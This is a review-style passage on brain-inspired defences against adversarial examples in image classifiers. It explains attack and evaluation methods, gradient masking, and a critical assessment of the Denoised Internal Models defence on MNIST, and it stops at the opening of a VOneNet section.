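# Neuroscience-inspired defences against adversarial examples: do thalamus-like preprocessing and sparse coding make networks more robust?

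## Adversarial examples, the early visual pathway and how a robustness gain is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered with a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most research concerns photographs. A neural network that correctly labels a picture of a car may label it a dog after an attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person barely notices. The name dates from work by Christian Szegedy and colleagues around 2014, although Serban, Poll and Visser (2020), in *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition*, trace the wider history to 2004, when researchers got spam past simple filters by editing the messages.

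People resist these perturbations far better than networks do, so some researchers have copied parts of the brain's early visual pathway into networks. These include filters modelled on the retina, staged processing modelled on the thalamus, and noisy or sparse representations modelled on the visual cortex. Often the copied part is a front end, a processing stage between the image and the trained classifier. Many defences of every kind have looked strong until somebody attacked them properly, so whether these additions make networks more robust depends heavily on how one measures robustness.

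### The attacker's problem

Take a classifier g that gives each possible class a score and picks the highest, and an image x that it correctly assigns to class c. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the attacker's task as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(g(z), c) over z, subject to ‖z − x‖ₚ ≤ ε and z ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

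Here z is the altered image, d is the number of pixel values, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's confidence in the correct class falls. The perturbation budget ε caps the distance between the altered image and the original. Any z within the budget that the classifier puts in a different class is an adversarial example.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a network of realistic size, so an attack only searches for a good z. Robust accuracy is the share of images a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. It is an upper bound on the model's accuracy under the best possible attack, so a better attack can lower it. Clean accuracy is the share of images the model classifies correctly without an attack.

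The subscript p names the norm, the rule for measuring distance. The ℓ0 norm counts how many values have changed, regardless of the size of each change. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes, and ℓ2 is ordinary Euclidean distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the size of the largest change, so an ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel as long as no value changes by more than ε.

The usual ℓ∞ budget for small colour images is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each value up or down by up to 8 levels, about 3.1% of the full range. A value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. An ℓ2 budget instead limits the combined size of all the changes. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard test set of 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values. With the common ℓ2 budget of 0.5, an attacker can shift all of them by about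 2.3 levels each, or shift a single value by half the range and leave the rest unchanged. Robust accuracies measured under different norms or budgets are not comparable, so a robust accuracy can't be interpreted without knowing both.

Measured robustness also depends on what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the architecture, the weights and how the defence works, while a black-box attacker can only query the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that evaluations should assume white-box access, because a defence that works only while its design stays secret is a poor one. If the defence is randomised, the attacker must know the distribution but need not know each fresh random draw.

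Researchers also test models separately on common corruptions, which are untargeted damage such as blur, noise or fog. To explain why random trials cannot replace an attack, Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure, whereas an adversary would search for it deliberately.

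### From one gradient step to AutoAttack

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is the simplest attack. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives the direction in which each pixel should move to raise the loss, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, c))

If the loss were exactly linear in the pixels, no other change within the same ℓ∞ limit would increase it more than FGSM's. Real networks are only roughly linear over short distances, and Carlini and colleagues warn that FGSM was not designed as a strong test of robustness.

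Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and looks at the gradient afresh each time:

xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xᵢ, c)))

The step size is α, and Proj clips any pixel outside the budget back to its edge. The attack usually starts from a random point inside the budget. With a budget of 8/255, a white-box attack of this type generally converges within 100 to 1,000 steps, though attacks on some defences have needed far more.

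PGD still depends on a well-chosen step size and loss, and Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that the tester doesn't have to choose them. It combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls. One uses the standard cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four. Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic models from published defences and got a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. In 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points.

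### Adversarial training, the baseline

The defence that has held up best is also the most direct. Adversarial training generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. Formally, it chooses the network's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the true label and E averages over the training images. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem again, and PGD supplies an approximate answer at every training step. Nothing in the method refers to biology.

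On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, an ordinarily trained network has a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The network from the 2018 paper that established PGD-based training reaches a robust accuracy of 44.04%. The best known robust accuracy is now 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%, from a very large adversarially trained network (a WideResNet-94-16) whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to its training data. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranks that network first.

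Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives a higher figure of 75.28% for the most robust CIFAR-10 model. This model is the same network with an added step, MeanSparse, that suppresses small deviations of internal features from their mean. The 75.28% was measured with AutoAttack alone. RobustBench also lists the result of an attack adapted to MeanSparse, which reduces the model's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the network without the step.

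Adversarial training tends to lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the 98 defended models on this leaderboard had an average clean accuracy of 87.49%, about 7.6 points below ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar architecture. Training against ℓ∞ perturbations also gives only limited protection against perturbations measured in other norms. A front end that made networks robust with less loss of clean accuracy, or against more kinds of perturbation at once, would be useful even if its robust accuracy fell short of 73.71%.

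### Gradient masking

Attacks such as PGD fail either because there are no adversarial examples within the budget or because there are many but the gradients do not lead to them. The second case, called gradient masking, leaves the network vulnerable to an attacker who finds those examples another way.

In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) describes a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained with single-step FGSM at a budget of 16/255. Its accuracy was 71% on clean images and rose to 77% under an FGSM attack at 8/255, but fell to zero under PGD and AutoAttack at the same budget. When Gomes plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient direction, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell, so a single long step overshot the region of high loss. A network trained with PGD at 8/255 had only 35% accuracy under FGSM, but its robustness was real, and it kept 27.5%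 accuracy under AutoAttack.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe three ways a defence can cause gradient masking. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, typically because the defence contains a non-differentiable step such as rounding or thresholding. Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next because the defence uses randomness. Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence passes the image through a long chain of computations, such as an iterative clean-up, and the gradient becomes extremely small or large during backpropagation. Seven of nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018 relied on one of these effects, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of them completely and the seventh partly.

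All three forms of gradient masking can arise in models that copy the visual system. Spiking and binarised units can shatter gradients, simulated neural variability makes them stochastic, and they can vanish over the many steps a recurrent circuit takes to settle. A designer can therefore introduce masking unintentionally.

Each form has a countermeasure. Suppose a front end h cleans the image before it reaches a classifier f, and h cannot be differentiated. A denoiser should return something close to its input, h(x) ≈ x, so the attacker can run the whole system forwards as usual and treat h as the identity in the backward pass. The substitute gradient is that of f, taken at the point h(x). Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA); it also works with closer approximations of h than the identity. For long iterative defences, they change variables so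 that the gradient no longer has to pass through the loop.

A random defence needs averaging. If a network adds noise to its units, one gradient reflects one draw of the noise, and the next classification will use another. The sign step makes matters worse, because for a pixel with a weak gradient the noise alone can decide the sign, and the attacker then spends the full step in an arbitrary direction. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, write the remedy as

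∇ₓ Eᵣ[fᵣ(x)] ≈ (1/n) · Σᵢ ∇ₓ f_{rᵢ}(x)

where each rᵢ is an independent draw of the randomness. With n draws the random error in the average shrinks by a factor of √n, and what remains points towards images that fool the model on most draws. The technique goes by the name expectation over transformation. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step when they tested nine randomised models, and found lower accuracy than reported for every one; one defence fell from 40.8% to 18.2%. Twenty is not a magic number. A noisier model needs more draws, and a careful tester increases n until the result stops moving.

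Athalye and colleagues also list symptoms that should make a reader suspicious of a reported gain:

- A single-step attack beats an iterative one.
- A black-box attack beats a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.

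These are hints, and a model can mask its gradients without showing any of them. Square Attack, the gradient-free part of AutoAttack, is a useful check. In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues switched on the parts of AutoAttack one at a time and found that Square Attack added almost nothing against three adversarially trained models. Against a sparse network known to mask its gradients, it raised AutoAttack's success rate from about 76% to about 87%.

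### From the retina to the visual cortex

Receptors at the back of the eye detect light, and several layers of retinal cells process their signals before the ganglion cells send the output to the brain. Each eye has more than a hundred million receptors but only about a million ganglion cells, so the retina compresses the signal heavily.

A ganglion cell's receptive field is the patch of the visual scene that affects the cell. This field typically has a centre-surround structure, in which light in the centre has the opposite effect from light in the ring around it. An ON-centre cell fires more when the centre brightens and less when the ring does, and an OFF-centre cell does the reverse. Modellers usually describe the field as a difference of two Gaussians, a narrow one minus a broad, shallow one. The cell therefore acts as a band-pass filter, nearly cancelling even illumination while responding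 strongly to spots and edges of the right size.

The retina also adjusts its sensitivity. This gain control keeps responses within a usable range from dusk to midday and from faint patterns to bold ones. A common model divides each cell's drive dᵢ by the pooled activity of its neighbours:

responseᵢ = dᵢ / (σ + Σⱼ wⱼ dⱼ)

The weights wⱼ set how much each neighbour counts, and σ keeps the denominator away from zero when the neighbours are barely active. It is not obvious that this division helps defend a network, because it raises the gain where contrast is low and so may amplify a faint perturbation on a plain patch of sky.

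Most of the retinal signals that support conscious vision travel to the lateral geniculate nucleus (LGN), the part of the thalamus that relays them to the cortex. Its relay cells have centre-surround receptive fields much like those of the ganglion cells that feed them, often with stronger suppression from the surround. Only about a tenth of the synapses on a relay cell, or fewer, come from the retina. The rest come from local inhibitory cells, the brainstem and, in large numbers, the cortex. These other inputs change how readily retinal signals pass through the LGN, depending on whether the animal is drowsy or alert and, to some extent, on what it is attending to.

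The LGN filters, normalises and gates signals. Its filtering removes some noise, as any band-pass filter would, but the LGN is not known to restore corrupted images. A network module that does this may be a good idea, but it resembles the thalamus mostly in its position between the input and the "cortex".

The relay cells project to the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical stage of vision. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered that many V1 cells respond to bars and edges at a particular angle and hardly at all to the same bar turned by ninety degrees. They called some of these simple cells, which respond according to exactly where the bar falls within the receptive field, and others complex cells, which tolerate small shifts. The standard model of a simple cell is a Gabor filter, a pattern of stripes that fades out under a Gaussian envelope. A complex cell combines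 the outputs of several such filters with the stripes in different positions. In primates, V1 has at least a hundred times as many neurons as the LGN has relay cells, so it represents the same image with many more cells.

V1 neurons are also noisy. When an animal sees the same image repeatedly, the number of spikes a cell fires varies from trial to trial. The variance is roughly equal to the mean, so a cell that averages ten spikes often fires seven or thirteen. Modellers who add neural noise to a network are imitating this variability. Whether it benefits the brain is an open question.

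### Sparse coding

One theory of why V1 cells have the receptive fields they do starts from economy. Sparse coding represents an input with a few active elements from a large dictionary. For an image patch x and a dictionary Φ, whose columns are small image patterns, the code a minimises

½ ‖x − Φa‖₂² + λ ‖a‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the mismatch between the patch and the weighted sum of patterns. The second is a penalty on activity, weighted by λ, so a larger λ gives fewer active elements and a cruder reconstruction. Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed in 1996 that when a dictionary is also learned this way from patches of natural scenes, its elements become localised, oriented and band-pass. They resemble the receptive fields of V1 simple cells, although the algorithm was given no information about V1. This result is the main link between sparse coding and the cortex.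 It shows that sparsity is sufficient to produce such fields, but not whether the cortex produces them in the same way.

A simplified case shows why sparse coding could improve robustness. If the dictionary elements are at right angles to one another and have unit length, the best code has a closed form. The coefficient for element i is its match bᵢ with the patch, shrunk towards zero by λ, or zero if the size of bᵢ is below λ. If a coefficient is zero, a perturbation too weak to push the size of bᵢ above λ leaves it at zero.

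The same case shows a weakness in the argument, because a threshold that removes random noise of a given size may do little against a chosen perturbation of the same size. An element spread evenly over an 8 × 8 patch has 64 entries of size 1/8. With a budget of 8/255 and random signs, the 64 small contributions mostly cancel, and the match typically moves by about 0.03. If the attacker copies the signs of the element, the contributions all add up and the match moves by 0.25, eight times as far. The threshold also does not block changes in the match of elements that are already active. Where an element stays silent, its gradient is zero, which creates a risk of gradient masking.

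### Two tests for a brain-inspired defence

A claimed gain must first hold under an adaptive attack, one designed for the particular defence, at a standard budget. The standard budgets are 8/255 in ℓ∞ or 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet (a much larger set of photographs in a thousand classes), and 0.3 in ℓ∞ for the handwritten digits of MNIST. A gain at a much smaller budget may be genuine, but it should be compared with adversarially trained models at that same budget rather than with the 73.71% on the leaderboard.

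AutoAttack is the minimum test of robustness. RobustBench treats it and adaptive attacks as complementary, and invites adaptive attacks especially where AutoAttack flags a result as suspect. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been adaptively evaluated by their inventors, and broke every one using only known tools. The inventors had usually reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without working out what the new defence required. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no automatic procedure can replace that analysis. A few checks still help a reader who cannot rerun the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether accuracy falls further, and plotting accuracy against the budget. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5 the attacker can turn any image into uniform grey, so if a model still beats guessing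 there, the attack is broken.

The other test is whether the biology explains the gain. Most of these defences include something that affects robustness whether or not brains have it. Noise blurs the decision boundary, and a low-pass filter removes fine detail that could contain a perturbation. Even rounding each pixel to 0 or 1, which has nothing to do with neuroscience, works on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. It undoes most of what an attacker can do with a budget of 0.3, since a black pixel raised to 0.3 rounds back to black.

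A defence should therefore be compared with a generic control, a model that keeps the defence's noise, blur or filtering but drops the biological detail. For a front end of Gabor filters with neural noise, the control might use random filters of the same size and number with noise of the same strength. For a retina-like filter, it could be an ordinary blur that removes the same amount of detail. Carlini and colleagues recommend a similar comparison to test the attack. They suggest removing the parts of a defence that are supposed to protect the model and attacking what is left. If it still looks robust, the attack may be at fault. With a generic control, the stripped model can also be truly robust, in which case the biological detail was not the source of the robustness.

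The control has to be tested with an attack as strong as the one used on the defence. It should also have similar clean accuracy, because a model can often gain accuracy on adversarial inputs by losing accuracy on clean ones, and vice versa. If a paper combines its front end with adversarial training, the natural control is adversarial training alone. Tramèr and colleagues found that many such combinations were *less* robust than plain adversarial training, because a defence that weakens the attack used in training also makes the training less effective.

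## Denoised Internal Models: a thalamus-like denoiser followed by one autoencoder per class

Denoised Internal Models (DIM), which Liu, Li and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper of the same name, is the most literal attempt to build the early visual pathway into a classifier. The paper appeared in *Machine Intelligence Research* in 2022. In DIM, a denoiser stands in for the thalamus and cleans up the image. Ten small autoencoders, one for each digit from 0 to 9, then stand in for V1. All the experiments use MNIST, a dataset of 28 × 28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits, white on black.

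### How the model classifies a digit

The denoiser D learns from pairs of images. Liu and colleagues take a clean digit x, add random noise η, and penalise the difference between the denoiser's output and the original:

L_D = E ‖D(x + η) − x‖²

Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and the training procedure randomly shifts them by up to 0.5 in either direction and also flips some by ±1. Together, the two kinds of noise are heavy, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 per pixel. Neither kind is adversarial, so the design depends on the assumption that a network that removes random noise will also remove adversarial noise.

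The second stage is a set of autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and then rebuild an image from it. Each class k has its own autoencoder Mₖ, which receives the denoised image z and learns by minimising

L_k = E ‖Mₖ(z) − 1[y = k] · x‖²

Here y is the true label, and the indicator 1[y = k] equals 1 if the image belongs to class k and 0 otherwise. The autoencoder for 7 therefore learns to reproduce every 7 and output a black image for every other digit. Liu and colleagues call these autoencoders internal models.

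To classify an image, the system runs all ten autoencoders and compares how bright their outputs are. If sₖ is the total brightness of output k, the share of class k is

pₖ = sₖ / Σⱼ sⱼ

and the prediction is the class with the largest share.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the only classes are 1, 7 and 9, and the input is a 7 with a total brightness (the sum of its pixel values) of 90. The 7 autoencoder reproduces most of it, with a total brightness of 84. The 9 autoencoder produces a faint smudge worth 14, because a 7 shares its long stroke with a 9, and the 1 autoencoder produces 7. The outputs sum to 105, so the shares are 80% for 7, 13% for 9 and 7% for 1. An attacker then adds a faint arc that begins to close the loop of a 9, and the denoiser removes only some of it. The outputs become 48 for the 7 autoencoder, 57 for the 9 and 15 for the 1, which gives shares of 40%, 47.5% and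 12.5%. The system now classifies the image as a 9, even though no autoencoder has reproduced the input well.

The score measures only the output's brightness, so a bright smudge can score as high as a crisp digit. DIM does not compare the output with the input at test time, and is therefore closer to an ordinary classifier than the word "autoencoder" suggests. Each network is trained to separate one class from the other nine, but it outputs a picture instead of a single number.

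### The thalamus and the engram cells

The denoiser resembles the LGN mainly in its position in the processing sequence. Liu and colleagues also use it to reduce the input's dimensionality, but in animals the retina does most of that reduction. The model also lacks the feedback that the LGN receives from the cortex.

The model's second stage draws on engram cells, which are active while an animal learns something and take part in recalling it later. In its announcement *The robustness problem of handwritten digits recognition well solved by ShanghaiTech researchers*, ShanghaiTech University (2022), where part of the team works, places these cells in layers 2 and 3 of V1 and says that only specific stimuli activate them. Each autoencoder is meant to mirror this by producing an image for one digit and a black output for the rest.

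The evidence does not fully support the analogy. The 2012 experiment on engram recall that Liu and colleagues cite studied the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, rather than V1. Evidence that a cell responds to a particular stimulus also doesn't show that a network responds to every handwritten 7, whatever its slant or thickness. Standard accounts of vision place that kind of category selectivity in areas well beyond V1.

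Liu and colleagues describe the second stage as inspired by sparse coding, but they use the term loosely. In dictionary-based sparse coding, each image activates a few elements from a large shared set, and each element helps to represent many different images. In DIM, one of ten autoencoders responds, and the class labels determine which one should. Nothing in the loss penalises activity inside an autoencoder, so its own code can be dense. Success for DIM would be evidence for denoising and for separate class models, but only very indirect evidence about sparse codes in the cortex.

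### Analysis by Synthesis, an earlier model with one autoencoder per class

DIM was not the first robust digit classifier with a separate generative model for each class. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, had built one called Analysis by Synthesis (ABS), and it is DIM's most important competitor. ABS asks how well each class could have produced the image. For each class, Schott and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a type that learns a probability distribution over images, using only examples of that class. Apart from constants, the score of an image x under class k is

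scoreₖ(x) = max over z of [ −‖Gₖ(z) − x‖² / 2σ² − KL(z) ]

Gₖ(z) is the image that the decoder for class k produces from the code z, and σ sets how closely that image has to match the input. KL(z) penalises codes that are unusual for the model. An image of a 7 scores badly under class 9 because no plausible code makes the class 9 decoder produce that image.

An autoencoder normally finds z with its encoder half. Schott and colleagues use the encoder only during training, because an attacker can fool it like any other neural network. At test time, ABS instead tries 8,000 random codes per class, picks the best and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. This is slow, but the score depends on the distance between two images, which a small change to the input can change only slightly. Schott and colleagues used this property to derive a lower bound on the ℓ2 perturbation an attacker needs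 to change the prediction, which averages about 0.69 over the test set.

"Denoised Internal Models" also explains why earlier defences that cleaned the image with a denoising autoencoder failed. Many adversarial images look like normal data, so the cleaning step has nothing to correct. The classifier behind it is also still as vulnerable as before, so the attacker only needs an input that fools the classifier after cleaning.

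Unlike ABS, DIM puts a denoiser in front and keeps the encoders at test time. This lets it classify an image in one quick forward pass. An attacker can also compute gradients through the whole model, which makes DIM easier to test than ABS. Only experiments can show whether the objection raised by Schott and colleagues applies to DIM's denoiser.

### The results on 42 attacks

Liu and colleagues ran 42 attacks from the open-source library Foolbox on DIM and on a variant called biDIM, which first rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. The most important limits on perturbation size here are 1.5 in ℓ2 and 0.3 in ℓ∞. For comparison, they also tested a plain convolutional neural network (CNN), a CNN with rounded pixels, an adversarially trained network, and ABS.

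They pooled the attacks by norm, so an image counts as correctly classified in ℓ2 only if the model gets it right under every ℓ2 attack. The main summary figure, minimum accuracy, is a model's pooled accuracy in its worst norm. BiDIM had the highest minimum accuracy, 45% in ℓ2, and the next best model had 41%. No single attack brought biDIM below 51%, but its pooled accuracy is lower because different attacks succeed on different images.

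Clean accuracy was 96%, compared with 99% for the other models. This is a large drop for MNIST, since it means about four times as many errors on ordinary digits.

DIM's measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Without rounding, DIM kept 85% accuracy under PGD in ℓ∞ but only 9% under the Brendel–Bethge attack in the same norm. PGD starts near the original image and needs a useful gradient there. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image that the model already gets wrong and moves along the decision boundary towards the original, so it needs useful gradients only at the boundary. The 76-point gap is a clear sign of gradient masking. One plausible cause is that an autoencoder that has learned to output black (all zeros) is at the bottom of its output range, where a small change to the input may have no measurable effect. Liu and colleagues deserve credit for running enough attacks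 to expose the problem, because PGD alone would have made DIM look like one of the most robust models of its time.

None of the 42 attacks was designed for DIM's two stages, but Schott and colleagues designed one for ABS, called Latent Descent. It finds the wrong class that best fits the image, generates an image with that class's decoder, and blends the original towards it in small steps until the prediction changes. An equivalent for DIM could bypass the brightness shares and directly raise the signal inside the wrong class's autoencoder, before the final step flattens it to black. Until somebody tries this, the reported accuracies are upper bounds, and it is unclear how close they are to DIM's true robustness.

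The comparison also leaves out a strong competitor, adversarial training against several norms at once. Training against a single norm does badly on any measure that takes the worst result across several. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019) showed this on MNIST in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*. A CNN trained against ℓ∞ attacks kept 90.3% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks, but only 13.6% against ℓ2 and 4.2% against ℓ1. They then trained the same CNN against all three norms together. At each step of the training attack, their method computes the best step under each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most.

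The resulting network had a clean accuracy of 98.3%. Its pooled accuracy was 62.7% in ℓ∞ at 0.3, 67.9% in ℓ2 at 2.0, and 65.0% in ℓ1 at 10. It classified 58.4% of images correctly under every attack in all three norms. The attacks are not identical to those in the DIM paper, so comparisons between the two sets of figures are only approximate. But this ordinary four-layer network has no biologically inspired parts, and its ℓ2 accuracy is 23 points above biDIM's, at a larger perturbation budget. biDIM does better only in ℓ∞, with 78%.

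### What rounding the pixels does

Most of biDIM's 78% comes from rounding the pixels. Without rounding, DIM scored only 8% in the ℓ∞ test, while a plain CNN with rounded pixels scored 69%. The denoiser and the ten autoencoders together therefore add about nine points to biDIM's result.

Schott and colleagues found the same pattern three years earlier. The table compares their pooled results with those for DIM, at budgets of 0.3 in ℓ∞ and 1.5 in ℓ2.

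| Model | Tested by | Accuracy in ℓ∞ | Accuracy in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain CNN | Schott and colleagues | 0% | 8% |
| CNN, rounded pixels | Schott and colleagues | 64% | 3% |
| ABS | Schott and colleagues | 8% | 80% |
| ABS, rounded pixels | Schott and colleagues | 77% | 39% |
| DIM | Liu and colleagues | 8% | 66% |
| biDIM (rounded pixels) | Liu and colleagues | 78% | 45% |

In all three pairs, rounding raises ℓ∞ accuracy by 64 to 70 points and lowers ℓ2 accuracy, even when the network has no generative model.

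The sizes of the two budgets explain why. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can't move a black or white pixel across the threshold of 0.5, so these pixels round back to their original values. Only the grey pixels along the edges of a stroke, with values between 0.2 and 0.8, can cross it.

An ℓ2 bound lets the attacker concentrate the whole perturbation on a few pixels, and rounding then helps the attacker. Turning a black pixel fully white normally takes a change of 1. With rounding, the attacker only needs to raise the pixel to 0.5, and the rounding step makes it white. Under a bound of 1.5, the squared changes can add up to at most 1.5² = 2.25. This allows two complete flips without rounding, since each adds 1² = 1, and nine with rounding, since each adds 0.5² = 0.25. Grey pixels can need even smaller changes, such as 0.1 for a pixel at 0.4.

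Adversarial training can also lead a network to threshold its inputs. Maini and colleagues found filters that act as thresholds in the first layer of CNNs trained on MNIST, and the networks with more of these filters were more vulnerable to gradient-free attacks in ℓ1 and ℓ2. Schott and colleagues found that fooling the best adversarially trained network of 2018 took a median ℓ∞ perturbation of 0.34, the same as for their CNN with rounded pixels.

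Because rounding blocks the gradient, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, when they attacked the rounded models. This is a reasonable start, but a thorough test would try several slopes, because a steep sigmoid imitates the rounding well but is nearly flat away from the threshold, while a gentle one has better gradients but imitates the rounding less closely. The test would also trim the perturbations afterwards, as Schott and colleagues did for their own rounded models by resetting each altered pixel either to its original value or to exactly 0.5. This makes the perturbation smaller without changing the prediction.

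Chen, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested rounding alone as a defence, with a smooth substitute for the rounding step in the backward pass. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, rounding to two levels raised an ordinary CNN's accuracy under attack from 0% to 75%, and to 81% after retraining on rounded images. Both figures are higher than the 64% and 69% above, probably because Chen and colleagues used one attack, while the other two groups pooled many.

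Chen and colleagues also worked out that rounding can be expected to help when pixel values fall into tight clusters that lie far apart, with the rounding levels at their centres. An attacker with a small budget then cannot move a pixel from one cluster to another, and for such data they proved robustness against every attack within the budget. MNIST comes close to this ideal, but photographs don't, because their pixel values are spread over the whole range and many lie near any threshold. Adding levels preserves more of the picture but also puts the levels closer together, so a smaller change moves a pixel from one to the next.

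On CIFAR-10, rounding each colour channel to two levels reduced an ordinary network's clean accuracy from 95% to 38%, and its accuracy under attack was 18% at a budget of only 2/255. Retraining on rounded images raised these to 80% and 46%. An adversarially trained network without rounding had about the same accuracy under attack, 45.5%, at a budget four times as large. BiDIM's best result therefore depends on a property of scanned digits that photographs lack.

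### The denoiser, the class models and a control trained on noise

Rounding does harm in ℓ2, so it can't explain DIM's 66% pooled accuracy there. Liu and colleagues tested the model with parts removed. Without the denoiser, accuracy was 51%, so the denoiser adds 15 points. A version in which all the classes share one encoder scored 65%, so making the ten models fully separate, which is supposed to imitate engram cells and sparse coding, adds about one point.

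That leaves the denoiser as the useful component, and its distinguishing feature is training on heavy random noise. The DIM paper does not include the obvious control, an ordinary classifier trained on noise of similar strength, but other researchers have tested one.

The method, randomized smoothing, comes from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). One trains a network on images with added Gaussian noise. At test time one adds fresh noise to many copies of the image, classifies every copy and takes the majority vote. If the winning class gets a fraction p of the votes over all possible noise, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

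R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a guarantee at the DIM budget of 1.5 requires Φ⁻¹(p) = 3, which means that the class has to win about 99.87% of the votes.

*SmoothMix* (2021), a paper on improving this method, includes the basic version as a baseline, using LeNet, a small CNN from the 1990s, with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 noisy copies per image. On MNIST, the baseline had a clean accuracy of 99.2%, and 67.3% of test images were both classified correctly and certified at a radius of 1.5.

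DIM's 66% is only an upper bound, while the 67.3% is a statistical guarantee that holds, with very high confidence for each image, against every possible ℓ2 attack. So a small network with noise and no biological structure matches DIM's figure on a much stricter standard, and it makes about a fifth as many errors on clean digits. The comparison is not quite even, because smoothing needs thousands of forward passes and DIM needs one. A CNN trained on the same noise but run only once would be a closer match, but no such result exists for DIM's set of attacks. On the available evidence, DIM's ℓ2 robustness looks like the usual benefit of training on noise.

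The geometry also explains why DIM, like unrounded ABS, has little robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. An attacker who changes all 784 pixels by 0.3 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, more than five times the ℓ2 budget of 1.5. Robustness to perturbations within that budget gives no reason to expect robustness to ones this large.

### Beyond handwritten digits

ShanghaiTech University described the robustness of digit recognition as "well solved" in its announcement. In 2018, Schott and colleagues had proposed calling MNIST solved when a model has at least 99% clean accuracy and its adversarial examples look to people as if they could belong to either class. DIM's clean accuracy is three points below that threshold, and the ℓ2 attacks together fooled biDIM on more than half of the digits.

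The team also announced that it would extend the model to real-world datasets. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an extension or an independent retest of DIM on MNIST.

Extending DIM to photographs would require changing how it detects rejections, as well as the size of its networks. DIM can treat a black output as a rejection because MNIST digits are white on black. In photographs, a faithful reconstruction of a black cat at night is also nearly black, and the brightness score would count it as a rejection. Some measure of how well the output matches the input would have to replace that score, which would bring DIM closer to ABS. But ABS also had trouble with photographs. Schott and colleagues got a clean accuracy of only 54% in a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10. They also note that using one autoencoder per class becomes computationally demanding as the number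 of classes grows, and ImageNet would need a thousand autoencoders.

Training on noise also works on photographs, although the protection is much weaker. At an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, the same method certifies 67.3% of MNIST digits but only 8.3% of CIFAR-10 images. At 0.5, the more usual radius for CIFAR-10, it certifies 42.8% of images, with a clean accuracy of 65.7%.

*DIGN* (2026), a more recent defence that is not inspired by the brain, tests noise and filtering more fully. It freezes an already robust network, inserts small trainable modules, and adjusts them with adversarial training under Gaussian noise. It also adds a filter when the network is in use. The evaluation covers CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. The adaptive attacks compute gradients through the noise, network and filter together, averaging them over many draws of the noise.

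## VOneNet: a model of the primary visual cortex placed before a network

VOneNet copies V1 in much more detail than DIM's class models, which resemble it only loosely. Its filters and noise levels are taken from recordings in monkeys, and it works on ordinary photographs. Dapello, Marques and colleagues introduced it in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness* (2020), after noticing that networks whose units better match V1 recordings are harder to attack.

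### The match with V1 and robustness

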